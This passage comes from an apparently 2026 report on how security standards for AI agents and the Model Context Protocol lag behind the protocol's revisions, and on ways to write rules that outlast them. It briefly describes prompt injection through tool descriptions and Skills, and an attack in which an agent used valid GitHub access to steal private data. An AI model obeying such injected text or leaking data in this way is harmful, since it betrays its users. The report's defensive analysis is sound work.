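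Two blog posts on identity followed. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the responses to the concept paper and warned against shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive requests for human approval. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Posts like these reach readers quickly, but an auditor can't treat them as requirements.

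The names of the centre and some of its projects changed during this work. An executive order of 29 September directed US departments to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST left earlier documents unchanged, so anyone looking for its work on agents now has to search under both the old and new names.

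#### The attack taxonomy

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with comments due by 18 December. The draft, which focuses on agents, classifies attacks and defines terms so that later standards can use the same language.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning took more than four years to go from first draft to final edition. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) appeared as a first draft in October 2019, and NIST replaced it with a new draft on 8 March 2023. The new draft was open for comment until 30 September, according to *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology* (Mitchell, 2023). A final edition came out in January 2024. The next edition followed on 24 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber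 Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*.

MCP's second revision appeared two days after the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, and three more followed before the November 2026 draft. NIST has shortened the comment period from 206 days in 2023 to 39 in 2026. This should help the taxonomy keep up, but small organisations will have less time to read and answer a long technical document.

#### What NIST has finished

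NIST does not yet have a set of security controls for agents, although it proposed five control overlays in August 2025, two of them for agents. One covers single agents and the other covers groups of agents working together. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, adapted from a general catalogue. US federal agencies use NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53.

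DHInsights reported that NIST expected to publish its first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but the year ended without one. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026. It offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January, and has no draft of either agent overlay.

Some related work has become final. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, reports on a May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. It presents participants' views and lists future work. The ten key practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA reached version 1.0 in October. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their advice to limit network access and route it through a monitored gateway also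 suits tool connections, but the practices are not a standard for MCP.

### Where other bodies stand

The IETF is closest to the problems MCP users face, because it works on how programs prove their identity and pass on authority. NIST's August post describes two IETF projects, ID-JAG and Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), as emerging standards. WIMSE covers the identity of programs that work across several systems. A third project, Transaction Tokens, would carry the context of an authorization through a chain of services or agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind passkeys, is studying agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

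ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, before MCP existed. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An organisation could meet the standard and still run an MCP server that accepts the wrong tokens. ISO/IEC 27090, which deals more specifically with security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

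In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they allowed the most delayed drafts to skip the final vote if the earlier vote was positive. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have the standards.

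ETSI was faster. By early 2026, it had turned the UK government's January 2025 code of practice for AI security into a European standard. ETSI started with a complete text, and it did not have to settle how an agent should use a tool because the standard's requirements apply to AI systems in general.

### Why the work is slow

#### The protocol changes during drafting

At MCP's average pace so far, about seven revisions would appear during a three-year ISO project. A detailed standard for MCP messages would probably become outdated, as parts of the NSA's paper did.

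However, this doesn't explain NIST's progress on overlays. Its overlay for predictive AI is still only an outline, even though predictive AI doesn't depend on MCP and includes long-established uses such as credit scoring. NIST gives no reason on its project page. Limited staff or competing priorities may matter as much as the speed of the technology.

#### New ways of connecting tools appear

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plugins in March 2023 and withdrew them in April 2024. MCP followed seven months later. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, and in October 2025 Anthropic released Agent Skills. If ISO and IEC had started a three-year project on plugins when OpenAI introduced them, the standard would have appeared about two years after OpenAI withdrew them.

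A Skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions in ordinary prose and sometimes scripts. For example, a company might write a Skill that explains how to prepare its monthly report. The host first gives the model only the Skill's name and a short description. If the description fits the user's task, the model reads the full instructions and may run any scripts.

Much of the security advice for MCP applies poorly to Skills, because a Skill's purpose is to give the model instructions. A gateway that inspects MCP traffic would also miss a script that the agent runs directly on the user's machine.

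MCP replaced plugins, but many agents use skills alongside MCP, so a standards body has to cover more connections at once. The OpenID Foundation, an identity standards group, also mentions WebMCP in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). WebMCP lets web pages offer tools to agents and keeps some of the web's existing risks.

Booth and colleagues define an agentic architecture by what it does, so their definition does not depend on one framework. Such an architecture takes instructions, gathers further context, processes the results, may act and then responds. The definition covers plugins, MCP and Skills. The succession of frameworks is therefore a good reason to delay a standard tied to one of them, but a weaker reason to delay general rules on access.

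#### Experts have not settled the terms

Two agents may use the same model but behave differently because their instructions and tools differ. The OpenID Foundation notes that current systems have no standard way to represent this difference, so an agent trusted for one purpose might reuse its identity for another. A standard for agent identity first has to define when two agents are the same.

The word "incident" presents a similar problem. In NIST's workshop report on AI incidents, the term includes attacks on AI systems. The key practices define a narrower "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. If an injected instruction causes an agent to delete files, the deletion counts as instructed under the practices, so it is not primarily a control incident. Both definitions are reasonable, but a company that counts only control incidents would leave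 out many of the attacks that concern MCP users.

The lack of agreed definitions hinders work on identity and incident reports, but it hardly affects a rule such as checking a token's audience, which doesn't require a definition of an agent.

#### There is no accepted test for prompt injection

Resistance to prompt injection has no yes-or-no test, and experts have not agreed on how to measure it. In its request, CAISI asked for ways to measure agent security, so NIST did not consider the question settled in January 2026.

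SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that prompt injection should be treated as rigorously as attacks on biometric systems already are. ISO/IEC 30107 covers the detection of those attacks, such as using a fake finger to fool a fingerprint reader or a mask to fool a face scanner.

The part of ISO/IEC 30107 on testing, first published in 2017, specifies how a laboratory should report the error rate for each kind of fake, such as a mask, but doesn't set a general pass mark. A standard for prompt injection could likewise require separate results for tool definitions and tool results. Test results for agents would become outdated faster, though, because an attacker can rewrite a sentence thousands of times with almost no effort or expense, while making a new mask takes time and materials.

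In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency says it supports a move to continuous monitoring and updates for AI security. This suggests a certificate based on one round of tests would not be enough. Repeated tests also need agreed methods, so this isn't a reason to postpone a standard for how to test and report.

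#### Several companies share responsibility

In the GitHub attack, the user, the model maker, the host maker and the server maker could each have prevented the theft, and different standards bodies may be responsible for the products involved. The workshop did not settle how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, which NIST lists as future work.

The `iss` field is an example of how divided responsibility slows a technical rule. MCP's maintainers do not yet require authorization servers to send the field, probably because many of these servers are general login products that other companies make for other purposes. Of the causes here, divided responsibility has perhaps the clearest direct evidence.

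#### The companies that know most also compete

Model developers know in detail about attacks on their own products, but they may not want rivals or customers to see that information. They may also resist costly requirements. The OpenID Foundation wants service providers to stop relying on fixed API keys, but noted in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic still required them for direct access to their models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, wants systems for identifying agents to work together so that they don't shut out new companies.

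Competition may affect what a standard contains, but there is little evidence that it has been a main cause of delay. Competitors jointly support MCP's foundation, and several helped with Gray Swan's public contest.

### Should standards come early or late?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many people depend on it and changes are expensive.

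A related idea, the pacing problem, is the growing gap between technology and the institutions that oversee it. In a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that the gap exists because laws tend to be written as if technology stands still, and because the institutions that revise them have become slower. NIST's shorter comment period is a small sign that an institution can speed up, though the missing overlays suggest the opposite.

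#### The case for waiting

Cybersecurity Dive reports that one of the trade groups that replied to NIST warned that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before experts know which work best. MCP's history gives this view some support. A standard based on the March 2025 revision would have included message batching, and one based on the November 2025 revision would have included sessions. The maintainers removed each feature in the next revision.

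A flawed standard can stay in use for years after its flaws become public. The standards body IEEE included the encryption method WEP in the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997, and by 2001 researchers had published a practical way to recover its keys. IEEE approved a full replacement in 2004, but much of the existing equipment could not run it. The payment card industry allowed shops to keep existing WEP networks until June 2010.

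But a slow process doesn't guarantee a sound design. WEP had gone through a formal standards process, yet few cryptographers examined it before its approval. Time for comments helps only if the right experts use it.

#### The case for acting early

The OpenID Foundation told NIST that companies sometimes give their identity teams days, not months, to provide agents with access to internal systems. The quickest method is often to reuse an existing API key. Members of its group had seen agents' stored tokens remain valid for four months, and agents at investment firms log in with a partner's own credentials. Companies then have to change each system built this way to meet a later standard.

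Anthropic (2026) called NIST's questions urgent and its request well-timed. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) welcomed the plan for guidelines as agent use rapidly accelerates. Mallah wrote the response for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI.

Old MCP servers have been slow to move to the July revision, which supports the concern about an installed base. Their operators could wait because clients could still use the old versions. A security standard that breaks compatibility would probably meet more resistance.

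#### How much was known in advance

Collingridge's dilemma is strongest when nobody can foresee the harm, but people already understood many of MCP's risks. The confused deputy has been known since 1988, and Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, two years before MCP's release. Most of the threats in the Coalition for Secure AI's paper are also older than MCP.

Standards bodies had little reason to wait for more evidence on stolen tokens, missing encryption or unchecked inputs. They have more reason to wait on agent identity and tests of prompt injection, where experts still disagree about definitions and methods. The trade group's warning was also about mandates. A voluntary standard that its writers can revise is less likely to lock in a poor design, although large customers may make it compulsory in practice.

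### Is there really much of a lag?

A sceptic could argue that standards have not lagged far behind MCP, because useful advice appeared within about a year of its wide adoption. That adoption can reasonably be dated to March 2025, when OpenAI announced support for MCP. Seven months later, *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security* (South, 2025) described existing ways to secure agents and listed the open identity problems. OWASP's list for agents came out nine months after the announcement, the Coalition's paper after ten and the NSA's after 14.

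The objection is right about advice, but an independent assessor can certify a product against a formal standard, and a law can refer to it. European companies had plenty of AI security advice from 2023 onward but still lacked the harmonised standards that would help them show compliance with the AI Act.

A formal standard would not solve every problem with deployed servers. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, yet many live MCP servers still require no authentication. In its August post, NIST says that organisations can already issue narrow tokens for a single service, and that DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. Much of the lag for credentials is therefore in adopting existing standards. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

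Human approval is a clearer case of a missing standard. NIST shares the concern about approval fatigue and says there may be no standards for it. It also warns that an agent could misuse elicitation, MCP's method for asking the user a question, to request passwords. For now, organisations have to rely on MCP's rule against using elicitation to request sensitive information, and on AI companies' experiments with "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions in advance.

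## How can security rules outlast a protocol revision?

Whichever way an organisation writes its security rules, somebody has work to do when MCP changes. The approaches in use differ mainly in what stays fixed and who does that work:

| Approach | What stays fixed | Who does the work when MCP changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse general identity standards | The rules for tokens and identities | MCP's maintainers, who fit the standards to the new messages |
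| State outcomes | The result that a product must achieve | Each developer, who finds a new way to achieve it |
| Publish dated editions | The publication dates | The publisher |
| Write policy that software can read | The policy file | Whoever maintains the link between the agent and the policy software |
| Enforce rules at a gateway | The organisation's rules for traffic | The gateway's supplier or operator |
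| Build security into the protocol | The protection, if later revisions keep it | The maintainers, then everyone who runs a client or server |

### One rule in three wordings

Suppose a shopping server stores each customer's basket, and a security team wants to stop customers from opening each other's. The team could write the rule in any of these ways:

1. "Bind the session identifier to the user."
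2. "Bind any handle that opens stored data to the authenticated user."
3. "A request carrying another user's handle must fail, and this is tested at every release."

The first wording names a mechanism. Under the November 2025 revision, a developer could follow that wording exactly by storing the user's ID with the session identifier and comparing the two on every request. The July 2026 revision removed the identifier. An auditor who kept this wording might mark the rule "not applicable" and never examine the basket number, which now gives access to the same data.

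The second wording still applies because it describes what the value does. It also covers older servers, where a session identifier that opens a basket is a handle in this sense. But it is less precise. A basket number is clearly a handle, but it is unclear whether a download link or the marker for the next page of search results is one. "Bind" could mean storing the owner's ID in a database or sealing it into the handle with a secret key, and a server without a login has no authenticated user to bind the handle to. Two competent developers could therefore build different things, and an auditor would struggle to show that either was wrong.

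An auditor can check the third wording with two accounts, Amira's and Ben's:

1. The tester creates a basket with Amira's token and notes its number.
2. The tester reads the basket with Amira's token, which must succeed.
3. The tester sends the same request with Ben's token. It must fail and reveal nothing about the contents.
4. The tester repeats this for every tool that accepts a handle, including those that change or delete a basket.

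Without step 2, a broken server that refused everyone would pass the test. Even with step 2, the test covers only the tools on the tester's list, so it could miss a new tool. The third wording is also too strict if Amira has chosen to share her basket with Ben, so it needs an exception for access the owner has granted.

A team can use the second wording as the lasting rule and the third as its test. It can then describe the mechanism for each MCP revision in a dated appendix. When the protocol changes, the team rewrites the appendix and adapts the test messages, but the rule can stay the same.

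### Outcomes that software can check

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define four outcomes mathematically. One is tool integrity, which means that a tool's definition at every call is the one the user approved:

def<sub>i</sub>(t) = def<sub>approved</sub>(t)

Here *t* is the tool and *i* is the moment of the call. Software can check that the equation holds by comparing hashes, as in pinning. The equation doesn't refer to any session or message type, so it still applies after the July revision. Part of the paper's model of how MCP works is out of date, however, because it includes the `initialize` handshake.

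Two of the other outcomes limit where data may flow and what permissions an agent may use. The fourth, context isolation, requires that what an agent learns from one server not influence its calls to another without permission. This is much harder to check because a language model mixes all its text together, and Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that nobody can practically trace each piece of information through it. An outcome can therefore be durable and precisely stated but still have no reliable test.

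### General identity standards

NIST argued in an August 2026 post that agent security should build on existing identity standards and practices. MCP's rule on token audience supports this. MCP added the rule in June 2025, when it adopted an existing OAuth standard, and both later revisions kept it.

MCP can also reuse new standards while they are still being developed. For example, its maintainers adopted ID-JAG, the IETF draft for company logins, as an extension. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) proposes testing whether clients and servers from different suppliers work together when they use ID-JAG.

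Some general standards also allow narrower permissions than a traditional scope. A scope such as `payments:write` may permit any payment. With Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST recommends, a client could ask for permission to pay one airline a specific amount.

One reader objected in the comments under the post that a service grants permission at a particular moment, but the agent may then switch tools, delegate the work or find another route to its goal. Each step can be authorised even if the overall result isn't what the user wanted. Another reader wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The GitHub attack supports both objections, since the agent used valid access to steal private data, and an identity standard can't determine whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose.

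### Editions on a fixed schedule

A publisher can promise new editions on set dates, such as every January and July. Readers can then plan for them, and a contract can cite one edition to give the supplier a fixed list of requirements.

New protocol revisions don't follow the publisher's schedule, however. An edition published on 1 July 2026 would have described an old revision four weeks later, and readers would have waited another 157 days for the January edition. A short supplement at each release candidate would reduce this delay. In 2026, the maintainers locked the candidate 68 days before the final version, which is enough time to correct a few pages. Each edition should also state which MCP revision it covers, so readers can tell when it is out of date.

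### Notice before MCP removes a feature

MCP's maintainers used to retire features case by case, sometimes without a deprecation period, as with message batching. In 2026 they adopted a common procedure, set out in the Model Context Protocol policy on retiring features:

1. A proposal explains why a feature should go and how developers can replace it, or states that they don't need to. Any replacement must be active by the time the deprecation takes effect.
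2. The feature becomes deprecated when the next revision containing that decision comes out. It also goes on a public register with its earliest removal date.
3. The best-supported official kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their code, and should warn developers who use it.
4. After at least twelve months, the maintainers may remove it in a new revision.

The maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days if no other fix exists and either attackers are exploiting the feature or someone has published a security advisory about it. The release candidate's announcement said removal would need a second proposal, but the final policy dropped this requirement. Anyone who writes guidance should therefore watch the register rather than wait for another public debate.

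The policy gives publishers at least a year to revise most advice about a feature due for removal. Publishers did not get that year for advice about sessions, because the maintainers removed sessions in the same revision that introduced the policy, calling this a foundational change that needed a "clean break". The Model Context Protocol register lists no removals under the policy yet, so the policy is still untested.

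The protocol also has no notice period for new features. All five risks missing from the NSA's paper came with new features, so a policy that covers only removals would not have given the agency advance notice of them.

Some developers may also miss the warnings. If a kit supports only the latest revision, someone who rarely updates it could jump from a version with no warning to one without the feature. Developers who don't use an official kit receive no warning in the protocol's messages. The policy lists both problems as open questions.

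#### Changes to tools

MCP's deprecation policy covers only the protocol's core, but agents depend directly on tool names and descriptions. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, examined all 20,359 servers in the public registry. Server authors can mark a whole server as deprecated, but not an individual tool, and the registry has no field for an end date or a structured link to a replacement. Only about 1.5% of servers had ever been marked as deprecated.

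Lane found that 96.9% of version numbers followed the recommended format, although nobody enforces it. Server authors apparently follow the advice they have, but there is none on changing a tool's description, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Such advice still matters for agents, even though they can adapt to some changes. An agent will probably cope if a developer renames a field from `qty` to `quantity`, which would break a conventional program. But Lane argues that agents handle changes in meaning, price or permission worse than people do. A person who loses access complains to the provider, whereas an agent may keep retrying or quietly stop producing results. Rewriting a tool's description can also change which tool the model chooses, even if the input schema stays the same. Lane therefore recommends giving as much notice for a new description as for a new schema.

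### Extensions with their own versions

An extension is an optional feature outside MCP's core specification. The client and server each declare the extensions they support. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, every extension has its own identifier, repository, maintainers and version, so it can change without a new revision of the core.

Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs, shows why it helps to start new features as extensions. The maintainers added an experimental version to the protocol's core in November 2025, learned from production use that it needed a redesign, and moved it to an extension in July 2026. Developers who had built on the first version had to migrate. If Tasks had begun as an extension, they would still have faced a redesign, but the core could have stayed the same.

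Security teams get a more stable core but have more version numbers to track. Two servers on the July revision can carry different risks if only one uses MCP Apps to display interactive panels. Guidance that is written for a core revision alone no longer fully identifies the software it covers.

### What conformance tests show about security

A change to the Model Context Protocol's observable behaviour now needs a matching conformance test before it becomes final. The test sends prepared messages to a program and compares its behaviour with the specification. According to the proposal behind this rule, the specification is in English, and the developers of each software development kit may translate it into code differently. The July revision was the first under the rule, according to Carleton (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers. The protocol's guidelines do not require any kit to support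 a change before it becomes final, so developers may not yet have software that follows it.

Tests work well for security rules whose correct outcome a tester can observe. A tester could name different tools in a request's header and body, and confirm that the server rejects the request. They could also send a client the wrong `iss` value and confirm that the client stops before sending the authorization code. Carleton says that simulated attacks of this kind can strengthen security guarantees.

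Other rules govern behavior that doesn't appear in protocol messages. *Conformance Coverage*, a list of tested and excluded requirements, excludes the rule that clients should show a meaningful error when a server refuses registration, because it concerns the user interface. Protocol messages also can't show whether an approval dialog displays the whole outgoing email, whether a client stores its tokens safely, or whether a tool secretly does more than its definition states. Tests with fixed messages can't establish that a model resists prompt injection.

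A server can be unsafe even if the kit used to build it passes every test, for example if the developer hasn't switched on the TypeScript kit's protection for client-held state. Tests of the finished server are more informative, and Carleton introduced a hosted service for them in September 2026.

#### Certificates that change with the protocol

MCP's closest equivalent to certification is its rating of official SDKs. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposes three tiers with measurable criteria. An SDK must pass all conformance tests for the top tier and 80% for the second. The criteria keep up with protocol changes because new rules bring new tests. But the 80% figure doesn't show which tests an SDK failed, and a missed security check matters more than a wrong error code.

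Criteria can keep pace with a protocol even when the products in use do not. The maintainers expected top-tier kits to support the July revision by its release, but in November most of the registry servers that researchers could check still supported only older revisions.

AIUC-1, a commercial certification scheme for AI agents launched in 2025, has a quarterly schedule for revising its requirements. A quarter is shorter than MCP's average gap of 158 days between revisions, but frequent revisions don't prove that the requirements keep up with the protocol. A better measure would be the number of days between a change in MCP, such as the move to handles, and a matching requirement in AIUC-1.

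### Policy that software can read

A person has to interpret a written rule such as "do not email customer data outside the company". A policy file puts the rule in a form that software can apply before each action. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that must not email outsiders:

1. The agent proposes a call to `send_email`.
2. The host pauses the call and passes its inputs to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules.
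3. The engine finds an outside address and returns "deny".
4. The host blocks the call.

The rule applies just before a tool call, a step that exists in every MCP revision, so the removal of sessions didn't affect it. The same file also works for agents written in different programming languages. Unlike ordinary permissions, policies can take account of earlier events. In another of Microsoft's examples, posting to Slack is safe until the agent has read a confidential document. The agent's Slack token doesn't change, but the policy engine can allow posts before the agent reads the document and block them afterwards.

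OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* has a similar purpose. It defines the points where agent software lets outside policies intervene, so an organisation can use the same controls across frameworks. The security company Zenity developed the standard, which joined OWASP in September 2026, according to Forkast. Version 0.1.0 has 16 intervention points, and a policy can allow, deny or modify an action, ask a person, or defer the decision. Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, says a simple product can implement a small mandatory core and add layers later, such as an inventory of components. Despite its name, ACS is a voluntary specification and not a formal standard.

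Microsoft calls its own format the Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. It has eight intervention points and a different set of answers, so a policy written for one ACS may not work with the other. Both formats are young (Microsoft's example uses version 0.3.1-beta), and either could change sooner than MCP does.

A policy also works only if the host consults it and gives it accurate information. A script that the agent starts outside the monitored points would not be checked. If a server renamed `send_email`, a rule tied to the old name might no longer match, so the policy should block any tool it doesn't list.

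### Enforcement at a gateway

Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind one gateway that authenticates callers, checks their permissions, limits traffic and keeps logs. An organisation can then change a rule once instead of on every server. The gateway still depends on the protocol, so one that tracked users by session identifier would have needed an update in July 2026.

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* divides MCP security into four layers: how tools run, the software for managing servers, outgoing connections, and the meaning of tool definitions. A gateway covers only two of these, both partially. It can miss flaws like CVE-2026-26118 in Microsoft's Azure MCP server, which let an attacker supply a malicious web address where the server expected an Azure resource identifier. The server would then send its access token to that address. Checking the caller's identity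 would not prevent this, but a network rule that let the server contact only approved addresses would, and that rule doesn't depend on the MCP revision.

Gateways can also pin tool definitions. To reduce reviewers' work, InfoQ suggests approving cosmetic changes automatically and holding the rest for a person. But an edit that seems cosmetic, such as a new sentence that appears to improve a tool's description, may contain an injected instruction. Holding every change to text that the model reads is safer, though reviewers will see more harmless edits.

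### Security inside the protocol

Security built into the protocol itself could reach every conforming product, including those whose developers never read guidance. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure version of MCP. A registry checks users, agents and servers and gives each a 32-character identity code. Both sides of a connection prove who they are, and each request carries a security context that records who delegated the work, how risky it is and how sensitive the data are. A policy engine could then refuse a sensitive operation unless a verified person appears in the chain of delegation.

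Somebody would have to run that registry and decide whom to admit, so people could no longer publish MCP servers freely. The design also ties its security context to a session. Under the July revision, SMCP would have to create its own sessions or attach the context to each request. Its identifier for a chain of calls should be easier to keep, because it follows the user's task. Hou and colleagues illustrate the design with examples and match its parts to known risks, but they do not measure how many attacks it stops.

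Acharya and Gupta propose another design, which combines narrow permissions, signed tool definitions, labels that track where data came from, and runtime checks. By their count, it would address 21 of 23 types of attack (91%), while none of 12 existing defences covers more than 34%. Both figures come from matching defences to attacks on paper, and they have not built the design. They also recommend "built-in session security" for future MCP revisions. Message signatures and protection against repeated messages would still be useful, but would now have to apply to individual requests.

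A protection added in a protocol revision would spread slowly. If the next revision required signed definitions, clients would have to keep accepting unsigned ones from older servers or lose access to those servers. If they kept accepting them, an attacker could present a malicious server as an old one.

### A review procedure for organisations

An organisation can prepare for the next revision in four steps:

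1. List every MCP server in use, with its owner, purpose, supported revisions, extensions and a hash of its tool definitions. Test for each revision separately, since a server may support several.
2. For each security rule, record the outcome, the mechanism under each revision in use, and a test.
3. Name a person who will review the rules when certain events occur.
4. After each review, run the tests on every revision still in use, including old ones.

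For step 2, two entries might look like this:

| Outcome | Mechanism in 2025-11-25 | Mechanism in 2026-07-28 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorised users can open stored data | Store the user's ID with the session identifier | Store the user's ID with each handle | Ben's token fails with Amira's identifier or handle |
| The gateway blocks forbidden tools | Read the tool's name in the body | Read the header, if the server compares it with the body | A forbidden call fails, even with a permitted name in the header |

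The following events should trigger a review:

| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers lock a release candidate | Rules that name a removed feature, and new features that no rule covers |
| A client or server adds or drops a revision | The mechanisms and tests for that revision |
| An extension changes version | Its permissions and anything it displays to users |
| A tool's definition changes | The new text, before the agent reads it |
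| A feature enters the deprecation register | Which servers use it, and when they must change |
| A server moves to a new host or authorization server | Its approval and stored credentials |
| Someone publishes a flaw in a server or kit | Whether to patch it or switch it off |
| A team gives a server a new purpose or more sensitive data | Its permissions and sandbox |
| Six months pass without a review | Whether the list of servers is still complete |

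Organisations that run their own servers also cause some of these events for others. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the most common problem in long-running MCP installations is the lack of a planned lifecycle. Before removing a tool, its owner can announce an end date and a replacement, then check the logs for agents that still call the old tool.
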